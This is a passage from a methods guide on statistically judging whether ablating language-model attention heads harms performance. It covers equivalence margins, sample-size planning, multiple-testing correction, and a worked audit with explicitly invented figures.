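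The margin should depend on how people will use the model and how far its score is above chance. On four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, a loss of 2 points is minor for a model that scores 90% but removes two fifths of the above-chance score of a model that scores 30%.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning the size of a test:

number of items = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / margin²

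The first number limits the risk of wrongly passing a damaged model to 5%, and the second gives an undamaged model an 80% chance of passing.

| Flip rate | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,092 items | 773 items | 124 items |
| 10% | 6,183 items | 1,546 items | 248 items |
| 20% | 12,366 items | 3,092 items | 495 items |

These figures apply when only a loss matters. Singh presents the formula as one for equivalence, which also requires ruling out an equally large gain. For that test, at a flip rate of 10% and a margin of 2 points, an undamaged model would have only about a 60% chance of passing with 1,546 items, and would need about 2,140 for an 80% chance. A small real loss also raises the number of items needed, by a factor of about four if the ablation lowers the score by 1 point and the margin is 2.

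Many published tests are too small to show whether performance changed. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 71% of them, the data showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. Of 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, none came with a margin stated in advance.

The opposite mistake is to treat every statistically significant difference as important. *NOLLI* (2026), which presents a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, set a margin of 10 points for the difference between the two languages. Four of the 12 models it compared showed a statistically significant difference, but of at most 4.8 points, so all four still passed.

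### Testing many tasks

If an ablation has no effect and a researcher tests it on 20 independent tasks at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant drop. Holm's correction guards against this. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

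The correction also affects how many random controls a study needs. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/12, or 0.0042. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, so no result could have passed. They therefore drew 250 random sets for their two most promising results.

A claim that the model still works on all 20 tasks doesn't need Holm's correction, because failing any one test is enough to reject it. But an undamaged model may fail a test by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only about a 1% chance of passing all 20. Raising its chance of passing all 20 to 80% would take about 3,900 items per test, at a flip rate of 10% and a margin of 2 points. If the researcher instead plans to name whichever tasks the model passes, the correction is needed again.

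### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim about a set of components | Suitable ablations | Controls | Downstream evaluations | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is unimportant | Zero, mean and resample, with the same procedure on every task; joint ablation with likely substitutes | Random sets of the same size and type; joint ablation with random partners | Knowledge, skills and safety behaviour, each with a margin | A loss beyond the margin on any task, or a much larger loss with likely substitutes than with random partners |
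| It is specific to a task | Mean or paired counterfactual, repeated with a second method | Sets selected for other tasks; matched random sets | The target task and others of similar format and difficulty | Other tasks suffer as much, or other tasks' sets harm the target as much |
| It is necessary for a task | Optimal constant or mean, with resampling as a check | Many random sets from the same layers | New items from the target task, with scores that have room to fall | The score stays within the margin, or random sets do as much harm |
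| It is sufficient for a task | Mean, resample or paired counterfactual on everything outside the set | Random sets of the same size; the same search on a nonsense task | Accuracy and faithfulness, on prompts that separate the rule from shortcuts | The score falls beyond the margin, or the set fails when the shortcut gives the wrong answer |

Each claim covers only the tasks and replacements that the researchers tested. A set of components can be necessary without being specific, as Li and Subramani found. It can also be sufficient without being necessary if another set can do the same job.

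### An audit of an invented report

Suppose researchers report that zeroing 20 of a model's 1,024 heads raises perplexity on Wikipedia text by 1%, from 8.00 to 8.08. They conclude that the model still works and the heads are unimportant. An auditor with access to the model checks this conclusion. All the figures are invented.

The auditor first checks the code, which correctly zeroes each head before the output projection. The rise in perplexity corresponds to 0.01 nats per token. Even if no token became easier to predict, the loss could have risen by 4 nats on one token in 400, so the model could have lost an ability that Wikipedia text rarely requires.

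The next step is to ablate 200 random sets of 20 heads, each with the same number in each layer as the original set. This raises perplexity by an average of 1.2%, and 118 of the 200 sets raise it by at least 1%. By this measure, the chosen heads are no more dispensable than most others in their layers.

The auditor then sets a margin of 3 points and tests both models on 2,000 items from each of six tasks. The safety tests cover harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The last column shows the upper end of the one-sided 95% interval for the loss.

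| Task | Intact | Ablated | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Largest plausible loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, written answers | 70.0% | 69.5% | 90 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics, written solutions | 60.0% | 59.0% | 120 | 100 | 2.2 |
| Following instructions | 80.0% | 79.0% | 96 | 76 | 2.1 |
| Finding information in long documents | 75.0% | 54.0% | 460 | 40 | 22.7 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 90.0% | 89.0% | 70 | 50 | 1.9 |
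| Answering harmless requests | 88.0% | 88.2% | 60 | 64 | 0.7 |

The model passes five of the tests with or without Holm's correction, but it loses 21 points on long documents. That loss is enough to reject the claim that the heads are unimportant.

To see whether these particular heads are responsible, the auditor repeats the long-document test with each of the 200 random sets ablated instead. This lowers the score by 1.6 points on average and never by more than 6. The rank test gives p = 1/201, or 0.005, which becomes 0.03 after correcting for six tasks. With the original heads ablated, the model solves 94% of simple sums placed at the end of the same documents, compared with 95% when intact, so it can still process long prompts.

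Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over general text, using the same averages in every test, lowers the long-document score by 18 points and leaves the other five losses within the margin. The averages are about 40% as large as the heads' typical outputs, so this replacement differs enough from zeroing to be a useful check on it. Most of the damage evidently comes from losing information about the current document, not from losing a constant output.

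The five passing scores could still depend on other heads taking over. The auditor finds 20 heads with similar attention patterns and tests mathematics again:

| Heads zeroed | Mathematics score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| The original 20 | 59.0% |
| The 20 similar heads | 58.0% |
| The original 20 and 20 random others, average | 56.5% |
| The original 20 and the 20 similar heads | 41.0% |

The losses from ablating each set of heads alone add up to 3 points, but ablating both sets together lowers the score by 19. The original heads can therefore help the model do mathematics, even though it does almost as well without them when the similar heads are intact.

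The auditor rewrites the report's conclusion as follows. With these 20 heads zeroed, the model stays within 3 points of its original scores on tests of written facts, mathematics, instruction following, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Its score on finding information in long documents drops by 21 points, far more than when random heads from the same layers are zeroed. The heads are therefore important for that task, and mathematics also depends on them when similar heads are missing.
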